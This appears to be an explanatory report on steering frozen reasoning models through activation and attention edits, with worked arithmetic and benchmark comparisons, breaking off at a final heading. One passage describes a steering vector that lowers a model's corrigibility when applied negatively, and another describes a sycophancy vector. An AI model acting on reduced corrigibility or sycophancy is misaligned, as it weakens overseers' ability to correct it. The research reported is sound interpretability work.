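# Training-free steering of large reasoning models: attention and activation interventions, and how to choose their strength

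## What does it mean to steer a frozen reasoning model?

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) popularized this type of model. The usual way to improve such a model at a task like competition mathematics is to train it further, which changes its weights, the billions of stored numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. Steering keeps the weights fixed, or frozen. A program instead alters some of the temporary numbers the model computes as it runs, which changes the text it writes.

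In this report, "steering" means any temporary change to a model's activations or attention while it runs. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) call this "state control" in *AI Steerability 360*, a toolkit from IBM Research. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" more narrowly, only for injecting vectors into the model's internal state, and notes that other papers also use it for prompt engineering. Most of the evidence on whether steering helps reasoning comes from open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and it may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

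### One token through one layer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. A transformer is easiest to understand by following a single token up through the layers, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) does. The model first looks up a vector for the token, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the small model GPT-2-XL). This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. An activation is any such vector inside the model, for one token at one layer.

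Each layer makes two additions to the stream, and rescales the vector to a standard size before computing each one. The first addition comes from attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. From the current token's stream, a head computes a query vector. From that stream and every earlier token's, it computes a key and a value. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. For each token j the head takes the dot product of the query and the key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension d, and passes the scores through a function called softmax:

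sⱼ = (query · keyⱼ) / √d,  aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, called attention weights. The head averages the tokens' value vectors, with aⱼ as the weight on token j, and the layer adds the result to the current token's stream. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the starting vector for "bank" might represent a financial institution, but heads that put weight on the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish" add the information that it is a riverbank.

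The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which works only on the current token's stream. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the program draws the next token from them, and the loop repeats with that token appended. A reasoning model can repeat this loop thousands of times on one problem, so an edit that barely changes each step has thousands of chances to help or harm the answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), for example, allowed 32,768 tokens per answer.

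An experimenter can intervene at several points in the loop. Inside an attention head, they can change the scores just before softmax or the attention weights it produces. They can also edit the head's output before it joins the residual stream, or edit the stream itself between layers. Since later layers add to the stream without erasing it, a vector inserted at a middle layer is still there at the last layer, and attention can carry it to later tokens.

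### The two general forms

An edit to activations usually has the form

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v is a steering vector (a direction in activation space) and α is the strength. At α = 0 nothing happens. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give a clean illustration with a vector for corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by the people in charge. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.45 at α = −1, 0.57 at α = 0 and 0.83 at α = 1. The dial is not always so obedient. Their sycophancy vector produced 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60 at the same settings, so the score fell slightly in both directions.

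An edit to attention multiplies the weights on some chosen tokens and then renormalises:

aⱼ′ = γⱼaⱼ / Σₘ γₘaₘ

Here γⱼ equals the strength γ for the chosen tokens and 1 for all others. At γ = 1 the weights don't change, because they already sum to 1. The chosen tokens' share of the total weight rises when γ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1, but not in proportion to γ. For example, doubling a weight of 0.2 gives 1/3 after renormalisation, not 0.4.

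Adjusting γ only changes how the head mixes information already in the context, because its output remains a weighted average of the same value vectors. Adding αv, by contrast, can push an activation to a value the unsteered model would never produce. Both methods leave the model unchanged at one strength, γ = 1 or α = 0, so a search that includes that strength can select no steering.

### Where the methods came from

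*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) traces the idea back to image generators, where moving a latent vector along one direction changed a facial expression, and to a 2017 text model with a single "sentiment neuron" that controlled the tone of the output. By 2022 researchers were finding steering vectors for frozen language models, but they had to run an optimisation for each new vector. Methods that needed less computation arrived in 2023.

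In June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models more truthful in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each attention head to separate true answers from false ones, kept the heads whose probes did best, and shifted those heads' outputs in the "true" direction at every generated token. This raised the truthfulness of the model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. Two months later, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added a scaled copy of it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt.

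In November 2023, *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced post-hoc attention steering, or PASTA, which lets the user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected heads, the method multiplies the attention weights on everything else by 0.01 and renormalises, which is the same as multiplying the weights on the marked part by 100 and renormalising. Panickssery and colleagues released a preprint on contrastive activation addition that December, which later papers usually cite as Rimsky et al. (2024). Their method replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs, to reduce noise in the vector, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt.

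This work targeted truthfulness, sentiment, instruction following and traits such as sycophancy rather than long reasoning. The methods all came out before o1. Whether the same edits raise accuracy on a problem that takes thousands of tokens to solve is a separate empirical question.

### What "training-free" leaves open

Papers on steering often call their methods training-free, meaning that the model's weights do not change. Most of these methods still use some data to build the direction, fit probes, or choose the layers, heads and strength.

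*ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rescales attention to the first token of the input without training any of the model's weights. The main version still uses labelled validation examples to sort the attention heads by how they respond and to find the scaling factor γ that gives the highest accuracy. A second version uses a batch of unlabelled inputs to find the setting that makes the model's next-token predictions least uncertain.

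The data used to fit a steering method can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues chose which attention heads to steer by testing each one separately on about 1,000 training examples per task. On LLaMA-7B, the average score over four tasks was 67.3 with a plain prompt and 73.5 with worked examples in the prompt. Steering heads chosen on the other three tasks raised the score to 85.9, and choosing them with examples from the tested task as well raised it to 95.5. The weights were the same in all four conditions, so the last gain of almost ten points came from adding labelled examples from the tested task to the data used to choose heads.

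Papers differ on which methods count as training-free. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, count contrastive activation addition as "train free" but not inference-time intervention, because the latter requires fitting probes. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, move further from training-free steering. They freeze the language model but do a good deal of training on a separate function that moves its activations in several small steps.

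It is more useful to ask what a method uses each set of data for. In their mathematics experiments, Cai and colleagues build steering vectors from 160 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, choose the layer and strength on 60 others, and report accuracy on the remaining 280. The set of 60 is a development split, which is a small labelled set used to choose the strength of an intervention and kept separate from the data used to build it and the data used to test it.

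### Prompting, decoding and fine-tuning

Miehling and colleagues classify ways of controlling a model by whether they act on the input, the weights or architecture, the internal state, or the output. Prompting acts on the input, so it needs no access to the model beyond a text box, and it is hard to beat when the goal fits into a sentence. Cai and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on following instructions such as "answer in lowercase" or "use no commas". Prompting succeeded 90 to 96% of the time, while the best method that acts on the internal state succeeded 28 to 39% of the time, depending on the model. The case for steering is better when no instruction obviously helps, such as when the goal is to get the right answer.

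Changes to the output come after the model has computed the logits for the next token. The program can alter those logits, as in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), forbid certain tokens, or sample differently. Such a change affects the next token and, through it, everything the model writes afterwards.

Steering affects a model only while the added code runs, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights until someone restores the old ones. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a first-order equivalence between their effects, which holds for small changes but may fail for large ones. The activation edits in that paper came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning in accuracy with 0.04% as many trained parameters, but they still required training. Methods that compute a steering vector by simple averaging do not. Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector in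 under five minutes on one GPU, whereas fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two.

Steering requires reading and overwriting activations or attention weights during the computation, which the ordinary interface to a commercial model does not allow. Even with an open model, fast implementations of attention may never expose the attention weights as an editable table. Han and colleagues get around this by scaling the query or key vectors instead.

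### The benchmarks and their noise

Five problem sets recur in the reasoning experiments. The table's last column gives an upper limit on the noise in a single run.

| Benchmark | Content | Problems | One problem is worth | Largest standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (test set) | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, mixed difficulty | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
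| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |
| AMC 2023 | US school mathematics competition | 40 | 2.5 points | 7.9 points |
| AIME (one year) | Harder follow-up to the AMC | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points |

Some papers combine several years of the AIME, as *TempQuant* (2026) does to reach 120 problems. GPQA Diamond is the only multiple-choice set of the five, and its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the makers of GPQA Diamond started with 448 questions and kept those that both expert annotators answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full 448, experts scored 65%, while non-experts, who averaged over half an hour with web access, scored 34%.

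Scores vary between runs because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and one different token early in a chain of thought can lead to a different solution. Developers advise against turning this randomness off. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives the recommended temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, as 0.6 to 1.0 for reasoning models. If the model solves each problem i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the standard deviation of one run's accuracy over n problems is √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n. This is at most 1/(2√n), the value in the table's last column.

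Measured standard deviations are lower, since a model solves many problems nearly always or nearly never. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations over eight runs of under 5 points on AIME, under 2 on GPQA and under 0.5 on its other benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and report standard deviations of up to 15 points on AIME 2024. That is well above the 9.1 points that independent answers allow, so the figure makes more sense as the gap between the best and worst runs.

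Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation by √K. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, which lowers the AIME limit to 2.9 points. *SHAPE* (2026) samples 32 answers per problem, which lowers it to 1.6. Averaging does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that results still varied between runs at temperature zero on tasks where models act as agents, and Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 accuracy differ by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

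Noise this large can produce what looks like a real improvement. On AIME 2024, a steering method that gains three points in a single run has solved one more problem. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models on that benchmark, the gains that recent training methods had shown over DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model all fell within the range of scores that DeepSeek's model got with different seeds.

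## How do attention interventions change what the model reads?

The simplest way to edit attention is to change the weight of a single token. Han and colleagues chose the first token of the input, which in Llama models only marks the start of the text. Many heads put a large share of their attention on this token whatever the text, which makes it an attention sink.

### Rescaling the first token

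Call the first token's weight a₀ and the other weights a₁, a₂ and so on. ZeroTuning multiplies a₀ by γ and then divides every weight by the new total, D:

a₀′ = γa₀ / D,  aᵢ′ = aᵢ / D for i ≥ 1,  D = γa₀ + (1 − a₀) = (γ − 1)a₀ + 1

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three tokens, and γ is 0.5. Then D is 0.7 and the new weights are about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The second token still has three times the weight of the third, because both weights change by the same factor, 1/D, but the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.29. With γ = 2, the weights become 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the gap shrinks to 0.125.

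If the first token instead starts with a weight of only 0.1, and the other two split the rest in the same 3:1 ratio, their weights are 0.675 and 0.225. With γ = 0.5, D is 0.95 and the new weights are about 0.05, 0.71 and 0.24. The gap between the other two tokens grows from 0.45 to 0.47, about 5%, compared with 43% in the first example. Even removing the first token completely (γ = 0) widens the gap only by a factor of 1/(1 − a₀), which is 2.5 when a₀ is 0.6 and 1.1 when a₀ is 0.1. Rescaling a sink therefore has a larger effect than rescaling other tokens, because a sink holds more weight that can be redistributed.

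Han and colleagues describe γ below 1 as sharpening the attention on the other tokens and γ above 1 as flattening it. That is true of the gaps but not of the ratios, as the head's new output makes clear:

o′ = a₀′v₀ + (1 − a₀′)c

Here v₀ is the first token's value vector, and c is the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their original attention. Since γ does not affect c, it changes the total weight on the other tokens but not their weights relative to one another. Those relative weights can still change in later layers, where the queries and keys depend on the edited outputs.

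Large reasoning models also have first-token attention that an intervention could adjust. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured where three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters direct their attention while writing the final answer. On 100 MATH-500 problems, all three still put a noticeable share on the first token.

### The best direction depends on the task

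To check whether the first token is special, Han and colleagues scaled the attention to one token position at a time by a factor γ, in every head and layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the first, second, third, middle and last tokens on SST-2 (labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and LogiQA (multiple-choice logic problems). Scaling the first token gave the largest and steadiest gains on all three, but accuracy rose with γ above 1 on SST-2 and with γ below 1 on BoolQ and LogiQA.

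They also report results with every head using one of two fixed values of γ. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and AQuA and MathQA consist of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

| Task | No steering | γ = 0.6 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 73.2 | 53.8 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 69.6 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| LogiQA | 39.4 | 40.2 | 37.4 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
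| AQuA | 25.7 | 22.5 | 28.5 |
| MathQA | 33.6 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Average of 7 classification tasks | 59.7 | 56.8 | 62.2 |
| Average of 7 multiple-choice tasks | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

On SST-2, changing γ in the wrong direction lowers the score by 19 points, while changing it in the right direction raises it by 13. The other differences are much smaller. LogiQA's scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions, so its gain of 0.8 points would be four questions. Neither fixed value of γ improves the multiple-choice average, and using either one for all seven tasks would have been slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged.

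Han and colleagues suggest that a higher γ helps with film reviews because sentiment depends on the whole sentence, while a lower γ helps with BoolQ because the model has to find the right part of a passage. It is less clear why a higher γ would also help with the mathematics problems and a lower γ with the logic problems, although those differences may just be noise.

### Choosing heads and strength with labelled examples

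Heads in the same model also respond differently to scaling. When Han and colleagues set γ to 1.5 in one head at a time, accuracy rose for some heads ("up-effective") and fell for others ("down-effective"). SST-2 had more up-effective heads and MMLU had more down-effective ones, which fits the scaling directions that worked when they scaled all heads together. Depth mattered less, as scaling the first, middle or last third of the layers produced similar trends on six tasks, though gains were smaller for the last third.

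The supervised version of ZeroTuning uses these differences by editing only the type of head that is more common on the task, and by default only the top 40% of the heads identified. Sorting the heads and searching for γ take four to five minutes on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 labelled examples per task. Searching for γ without selecting heads raised Llama's classification average from 59.7% to 64.6%, and selecting heads as well raised it to 71.4%. On multiple-choice tasks, the average rose from 58.8% to 60.5% with the search alone and to 61.5% with head selection added. Scaling both up-effective and down-effective heads, in opposite directions, worked no better than scaling one type, which is surprising if the heads act independently.

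The averages for three models are below.

| Model | Classification, before → after | Multiple choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 → 71.4 | 58.8 → 61.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.1 → 68.2 | 63.1 → 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 67.7 → 71.9 | 60.1 → 62.2 |

ZeroTuning did better on Llama than Auto-PASTA, which uses a language model to pick the important tokens and emphasises them. Auto-PASTA averaged 63.7% on classification and 60.2% on multiple choice. ZeroTuning also raised scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, from 7.80 to 7.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.65 to 6.92 for Llama-2-13B.

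Much of the classification gain seems to come from getting the model to answer in the right format. One of the seven tasks, SUBJ, asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, so guessing should score about 50%. Qwen-2-7B scored 13% without steering and 54% with it. The 13% score suggests that the unsteered model usually gave neither allowed answer. SUBJ alone accounts for nearly half of Qwen's average gain. Han and colleagues also saw Llama answer "neutral" on SST-2, where the only valid answers are "positive" and "negative".

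A worked example in the prompt can fix the same problem. On BoolQ, ZeroTuning added 12.8 points when the prompt had no examples, 2.0 points with one and 1.6 points with two. With two examples and no steering, Llama scored 83.4%, slightly above the 82.4% that ZeroTuning reached with none. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the same 500 labelled examples also helped a lot, raising accuracy from 69.6% to 81.2%. Combining fine-tuning with ZeroTuning raised it to 83.6%.

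These results provide little evidence about long reasoning. Nearly all the tasks are classification or multiple choice, and the models appear to have answered most of them briefly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.7% on AQuA without steering and 30.4% with ZeroTuning, but other researchers got 50.8% from the same model by asking it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1-14B is the only large reasoning model tested. With ZeroTuning, its score rose from 38.7% to 39.1% on AQuA, from 38.2% to 39.8% on MathQA and from 27.8% to 35.6% on LogiQA. Such low starting scores suggest that it was not using its usual long chain of thought.

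### Linking rule labels to their rules

ZeroTuning works without identifying which parts of the text matter. In some problems the text shows which parts matter, and an intervention can use this. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which every rule has a label, such as "Rule8: Rough things are blue". The prompt contains two worked examples in a semi-symbolic style, where each step names the fact and rule it uses, then adds the conclusion to a list of known facts. When a step mentions "Rule8", the rule's content may be hundreds of tokens back, so Attention-Aware Intervention strengthens the link between the mention and the content.

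The first stage selects heads by their attention patterns. A head's attention weights form a square grid, with a row for each token doing the reading and a column for each token it can read. The method marks every cell with a weight above 0.04, then computes a diagonal score, the share of marked cells whose neighbour one row down and one column to the right is also marked. A high score can mean that each token mostly reads itself (an "anchor head") or that a stretch of text reads an earlier stretch word by word (a "copy head"). The method keeps heads that score above 0.3, typically 7 to 20% of the total. Unlike ZeroTuning's head selection, this stage needs no labelled answers.

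The second stage edits the selected heads' scores before softmax. When the token doing the reading is a rule label, the method adds a bonus to the scores of the tokens in that rule and sets the scores of tokens in other rules to minus infinity:

sⱼ′ = sⱼ + c · median(s) + b  for tokens in the same rule,  sⱼ′ = −∞  for tokens in other rules

The constants c and b, which default to 1 and 0, control the strength. The median adapts the bonus to each head, since some heads produce much larger scores than others. Adding m to a score multiplies the token's weight by eᵐ before renormalisation, so it is equivalent to multiplying by γ = eᵐ. A score of minus infinity corresponds to γ = 0.

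The intervention runs only while the model reads the prompt. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a label in the list of rules can't attend to the rule that follows it. The bonus can therefore link labels to rule contents only in the worked examples, where the reasoning mentions rules the model has already read. The intervention switches off before the model writes the new problem's reasoning, so any benefit there comes indirectly, through the altered keys and values that the model stores for the prompt.

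Nguyen and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks, with and without the intervention, using the same prompt. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA require chains of five deductions, Logical Deduction involves putting objects in order, and FOLIO uses logic problems written by experts.

| Model | ProofWriter (600 problems) | PrOntoQA (500) | Logical Deduction (300) | FOLIO (204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
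| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 → 82.5 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 88.0 → 89.7 | 69.6 → 71.1 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 65.0 → 67.5 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 51.3 → 54.3 | 64.2 → 64.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 76.3 → 76.3 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 70.6 → 72.1 |

Nine of the twelve scores rose, two did not change and one fell. The largest gain, 3 points for OLMo-2 on Logical Deduction, amounts to nine more problems solved. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so there is no sampling noise, but any single gain is still very uncertain because the tests are small. The consistency across models is better evidence than the size of the gains.

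The wording of the prompt mattered more than the intervention. Without the intervention, Qwen3-32B scored 74.7% on Logical Deduction with a more compact version of the semi-symbolic style, 13 points lower than with the full version. The intervention recovered only 0.7 of those points. Its largest gain for any model also came with the compact prompt, when it raised Qwen3-32B's score on FOLIO from 70.6% to 75.0%. On GSM8K, it improved the three models' scores by 0.1 to 0.5 points, or one to six problems out of 1,319.

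Nguyen and colleagues also tried editing all heads, and editing the "aggregation heads" (30 to 40% of the total), in which many later tokens attend to the same earlier one. These broader edits sometimes helped more, particularly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the results were less consistent across models and datasets. Accuracy with the narrower selection changed little over a range of thresholds and strengths.

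### Keeping the question and the plan in view

In a long chain of thought, the relevant text changes as the model works. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that their distilled models' answer tokens attended substantially to the chain of thought and relatively little to the question. This may be harmless, since the question is short and the reasoning may have restated whatever matters. But if a model loses track of the question, directing attention back to it might help.

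Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) try this with a method called ATAR in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*. Their prompt asks the model to alternate between writing a plan step and carrying it out. ATAR emphasises the original question while the model writes a step, and both the question and that step while the model carries it out. Both targets were necessary. On AQuA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.8% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, 40.9% when ATAR emphasised only the current plan step, and 55.5% when it emphasised the question as well. Also emphasising all earlier plan steps lowered the score to 53.2%.

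The strength of the emphasis depends on how confident the model is:

ωⱼ = ω · (1/m) Σₖ (1/pₖ)

Here ω is a base strength and the sum runs over the probabilities pₖ that the model gave to the m tokens of step j. A single improbable token can greatly increase the strength. If a step has three tokens, each with probability 0.9, the base strength is multiplied by 1.1. Lowering one of those probabilities to 0.1 raises the multiplier to 4.1. The program then limits the result to a set range.

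Despite the method's name, its main version changes the model's output rather than its attention, so it isn't steering in the sense used here. It uses Selective Prompt Anchoring, which runs the model a second time with the chosen tokens masked and uses the result to adjust the next-token logits. Zhang, Tian and Zhang also tested a version that uses PASTA to change the attention weights, but only on an older Llama model and three benchmarks. With this version, accuracy rose from 24.2% under an ordinary step-by-step prompt to 26.5% on AQuA, from 57.6% to 60.4% on StrategyQA (commonsense questions that take several steps) and from 31.7% to 33.7% on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks. The logit version reached 29.2%, 59.8% and 35.0%. The AQuA gain from editing attention is about six questions, and part of it may come from the planning prompt.

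For the logit version, an ablation on two newer models separates the two effects:

| Model and method | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary step-by-step prompt | 77.0 | 50.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, planning prompt only | 79.0 | 53.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ATAR | 83.9 | 55.5 | 50.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, ordinary step-by-step prompt | 84.5 | 61.8 | 61.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, planning prompt only | 78.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
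| Phi-4-mini, ATAR | 88.0 | 68.5 | 62.6 |

For Llama on MATH-500, the planning prompt accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 points gained. For Phi-4-mini, the planning prompt alone lowers all three scores, but adding the emphasis raises them above their ordinary-prompt levels. On MATH-500, the emphasis adds 7.2 points to the planning-prompt score, but the result is only 1.4 points higher than with the ordinary prompt.

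ATAR beat the ordinary step-by-step prompt on all six benchmarks for all six models tested, which had 3 to 30 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 15.4 points, with the largest for Llama-3.2-3B on the BIG-Bench tasks. None of the six models was a large reasoning model. On MATH-500, models from the same families that were trained to reason scored higher than ATAR in all four comparisons. Phi-4-mini scored 62.6% with ATAR, compared with 87.8% for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and Qwen3-30B scored 93.6% with ATAR, compared with 95.6% for its reasoning counterpart. ATAR beat the reasoning models more often on commonsense questions.

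More attention to the question did not guarantee that the model understood it. Zhang, Tian and Zhang read 300 of ATAR's wrong answers and attributed 42% to faulty reasoning, 30% to misunderstanding the problem, 21.5% to calculation errors and the rest to bad plans. ATAR was also slightly worse than ordinary step-by-step prompting when the reasoning chain had five steps or fewer.

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR, a method that edits attention weights to stop reasoning models from reflecting endlessly or repeating themselves until they run out of tokens. They tested it on five large reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. RADAR measures how attention divides between the prompt and the text written so far, and uses a small trained classifier to detect when the reasoning has gone wrong. It then rescales the weights in selected layers. If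 the prompt's current share of attention is M and its share in normal reasoning of the same length would be A, RADAR multiplies the weights on prompt tokens by A/M and those on generated tokens by (1 − A)/(1 − M), so the weights still sum to 1. A second adjustment reduces the weight on generated tokens that receive an unusually large share of the attention within the generated text.

On prompts designed to cause runaway reasoning, the share of outputs that ended in a loop fell from 37.0% to 27.2% on average, and every model's share fell, by 2.4 to 16 points. Average accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. Changes for individual models ranged from −0.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to +10.4 points for Qwen3.6-27B. The individual models' accuracies are all multiples of 0.8, which fits a test of 125 problems, so the 10.4-point gain would be 13 problems. The reduction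 in looping looks reliable, but a larger test is needed to confirm the gain in accuracy.

### Changing how concentrated attention is

The methods so far raise or lower the weights of particular tokens. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Thermometer of Thoughts*, change how concentrated attention is over all tokens at once. They divide every score by an attention temperature τ before softmax:

aⱼ(τ) = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ/τ)

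Unlike ZeroTuning, changing the attention temperature τ alters the ratio between any two unequal weights, from r to r^(1/τ). At τ = 1.1, a ratio of 3 becomes 2.7, and at τ = 0.9 it becomes 3.4. A temperature above 1 moves weight from the most-read tokens to the rest, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. In a chain of thousands of tokens, most have tiny weights, but their combined share can change a good deal.

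Sampling temperature, by contrast, acts on the logits after the model has computed them. It can't change which next token is most probable, whereas attention temperature can. The two also seem to affect the text differently. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to classify each step in solutions to AIME 2024 problems as either continuing the previous step or changing course, such as by checking a result or trying another approach. Changes of course became more common as attention temperature rose, but not as sampling temperature rose.

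The best attention temperature depended on how hard the problem was. On MATH-500, lower temperatures led Qwen3-1.7B to write shorter answers to the easiest problems and avoid some of the mistakes that came with overthinking. On the hardest problems, higher temperatures led to longer answers and better accuracy. Yu and colleagues kept the temperature, τ, between 0.9 and 1.1, where text quality stayed stable.

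For every problem, they sampled ten answers at each of 11 attention temperatures from 0.9 to 1.1, instead of looking for one best τ for each benchmark. They compared the results with two baselines, one that used a sampling temperature of 0.8 throughout and one that used 11 sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. They report Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten is correct. The models were all small, with 0.6 to 1.8 billion parameters. The table gives Pass@1 / Pass@10 for two of them.

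| Model and benchmark | Fixed temperatures | Varied sampling temperature | Varied attention temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 / 92.1 | 73.5 / 92.8 | 74.0 / 93.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 16.3 / 47.9 | 21.0 / 51.2 | 24.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 23.2 / 51.4 | 30.3 / 56.3 | 26.1 / 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.6 / 90.5 | 78.2 / 92.9 | 78.7 / 93.4 |
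| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.2 / 42.9 | 17.7 / 44.8 | 20.5 / 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.7 / 43.4 | 23.1 / 46.9 | 22.3 / 46.4 |

Yu and colleagues report that attention temperature improves Pass@10 over fixed temperatures by 6.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 14.2% for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over seven benchmarks. These are relative gains, equal to 3.8 and 5.2 percentage points. Varying the sampling temperature, which requires no access to the model's internals, achieves most of the gain for the larger model and more than half for the smaller one, falling short of attention temperature by 0.5 and 2.0 points respectively. Across all four models and seven benchmarks, attention temperature scored higher in 49 of 56 comparisons, although many of the margins were under a point. On GPQA, every Pass@1 score was between 22% and 27%, about what guessing would give.

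A higher Pass@10 is useful only if something can identify the correct answer among the ten, so Yu and colleagues added a voting rule. If more than 45% of the answers at low attention temperatures agree, the rule picks the most common of them. Otherwise it counts all the answers, giving slightly more weight to those from higher temperatures. With this rule instead of a simple majority vote, the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.2% on MATH-500 and from 30.0% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, which is two more problems out of 30. The reported MATH-500 and GSM8K scores for Qwen3-0.6B are probably a little too high, because they are the best from a search over 25 settings of the voting rule on those same benchmarks.

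In these experiments every head used the same temperature at any one time. Choosing a random temperature for each layer lowered Pass@10 by 2.4% on average, and choosing one for each head lowered it by 2.9%. Han and colleagues gained a lot from treating heads differently, but they used labelled examples to decide how.

### Directing attention to images

Models that read both images and text turn each image into a series of tokens, which compete for attention with the question and the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input. In *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of attention on image tokens to attention on system tokens in ten models of about 7 billion parameters. Models with a higher ratio did much better on visual mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.96. The models also differed in their training, so the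 correlation alone does not show that attention caused the better results.

Luo and colleagues then intervened in three of the models, increasing the influence of image tokens and reducing that of system tokens in every layer. Accuracy on three visual mathematics benchmarks rose by 1 to 2%, and cutting the influence of system tokens by up to 40% did no harm. Attention therefore seems to matter, but shifting it improved accuracy much less than the differences between models would suggest. They also gained an average of 7.0% on seven benchmarks by training a model to attend more to images, though that training included new reasoning examples.

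Another approach to multimodal models scales the whole output of selected heads and leaves the attention weights unchanged. It amplifies "perception heads", which attend strongly to the image and sit mainly in earlier layers, and "reasoning heads", which attend mostly to text in later layers. The other heads keep their normal strength, because weakening them might remove something useful. Scaling a head's output changes the size of its contribution but not what the head reads. CREST, a method for text-only reasoning models, also edits head outputs rather than attention weights.

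### When the software hides the weights

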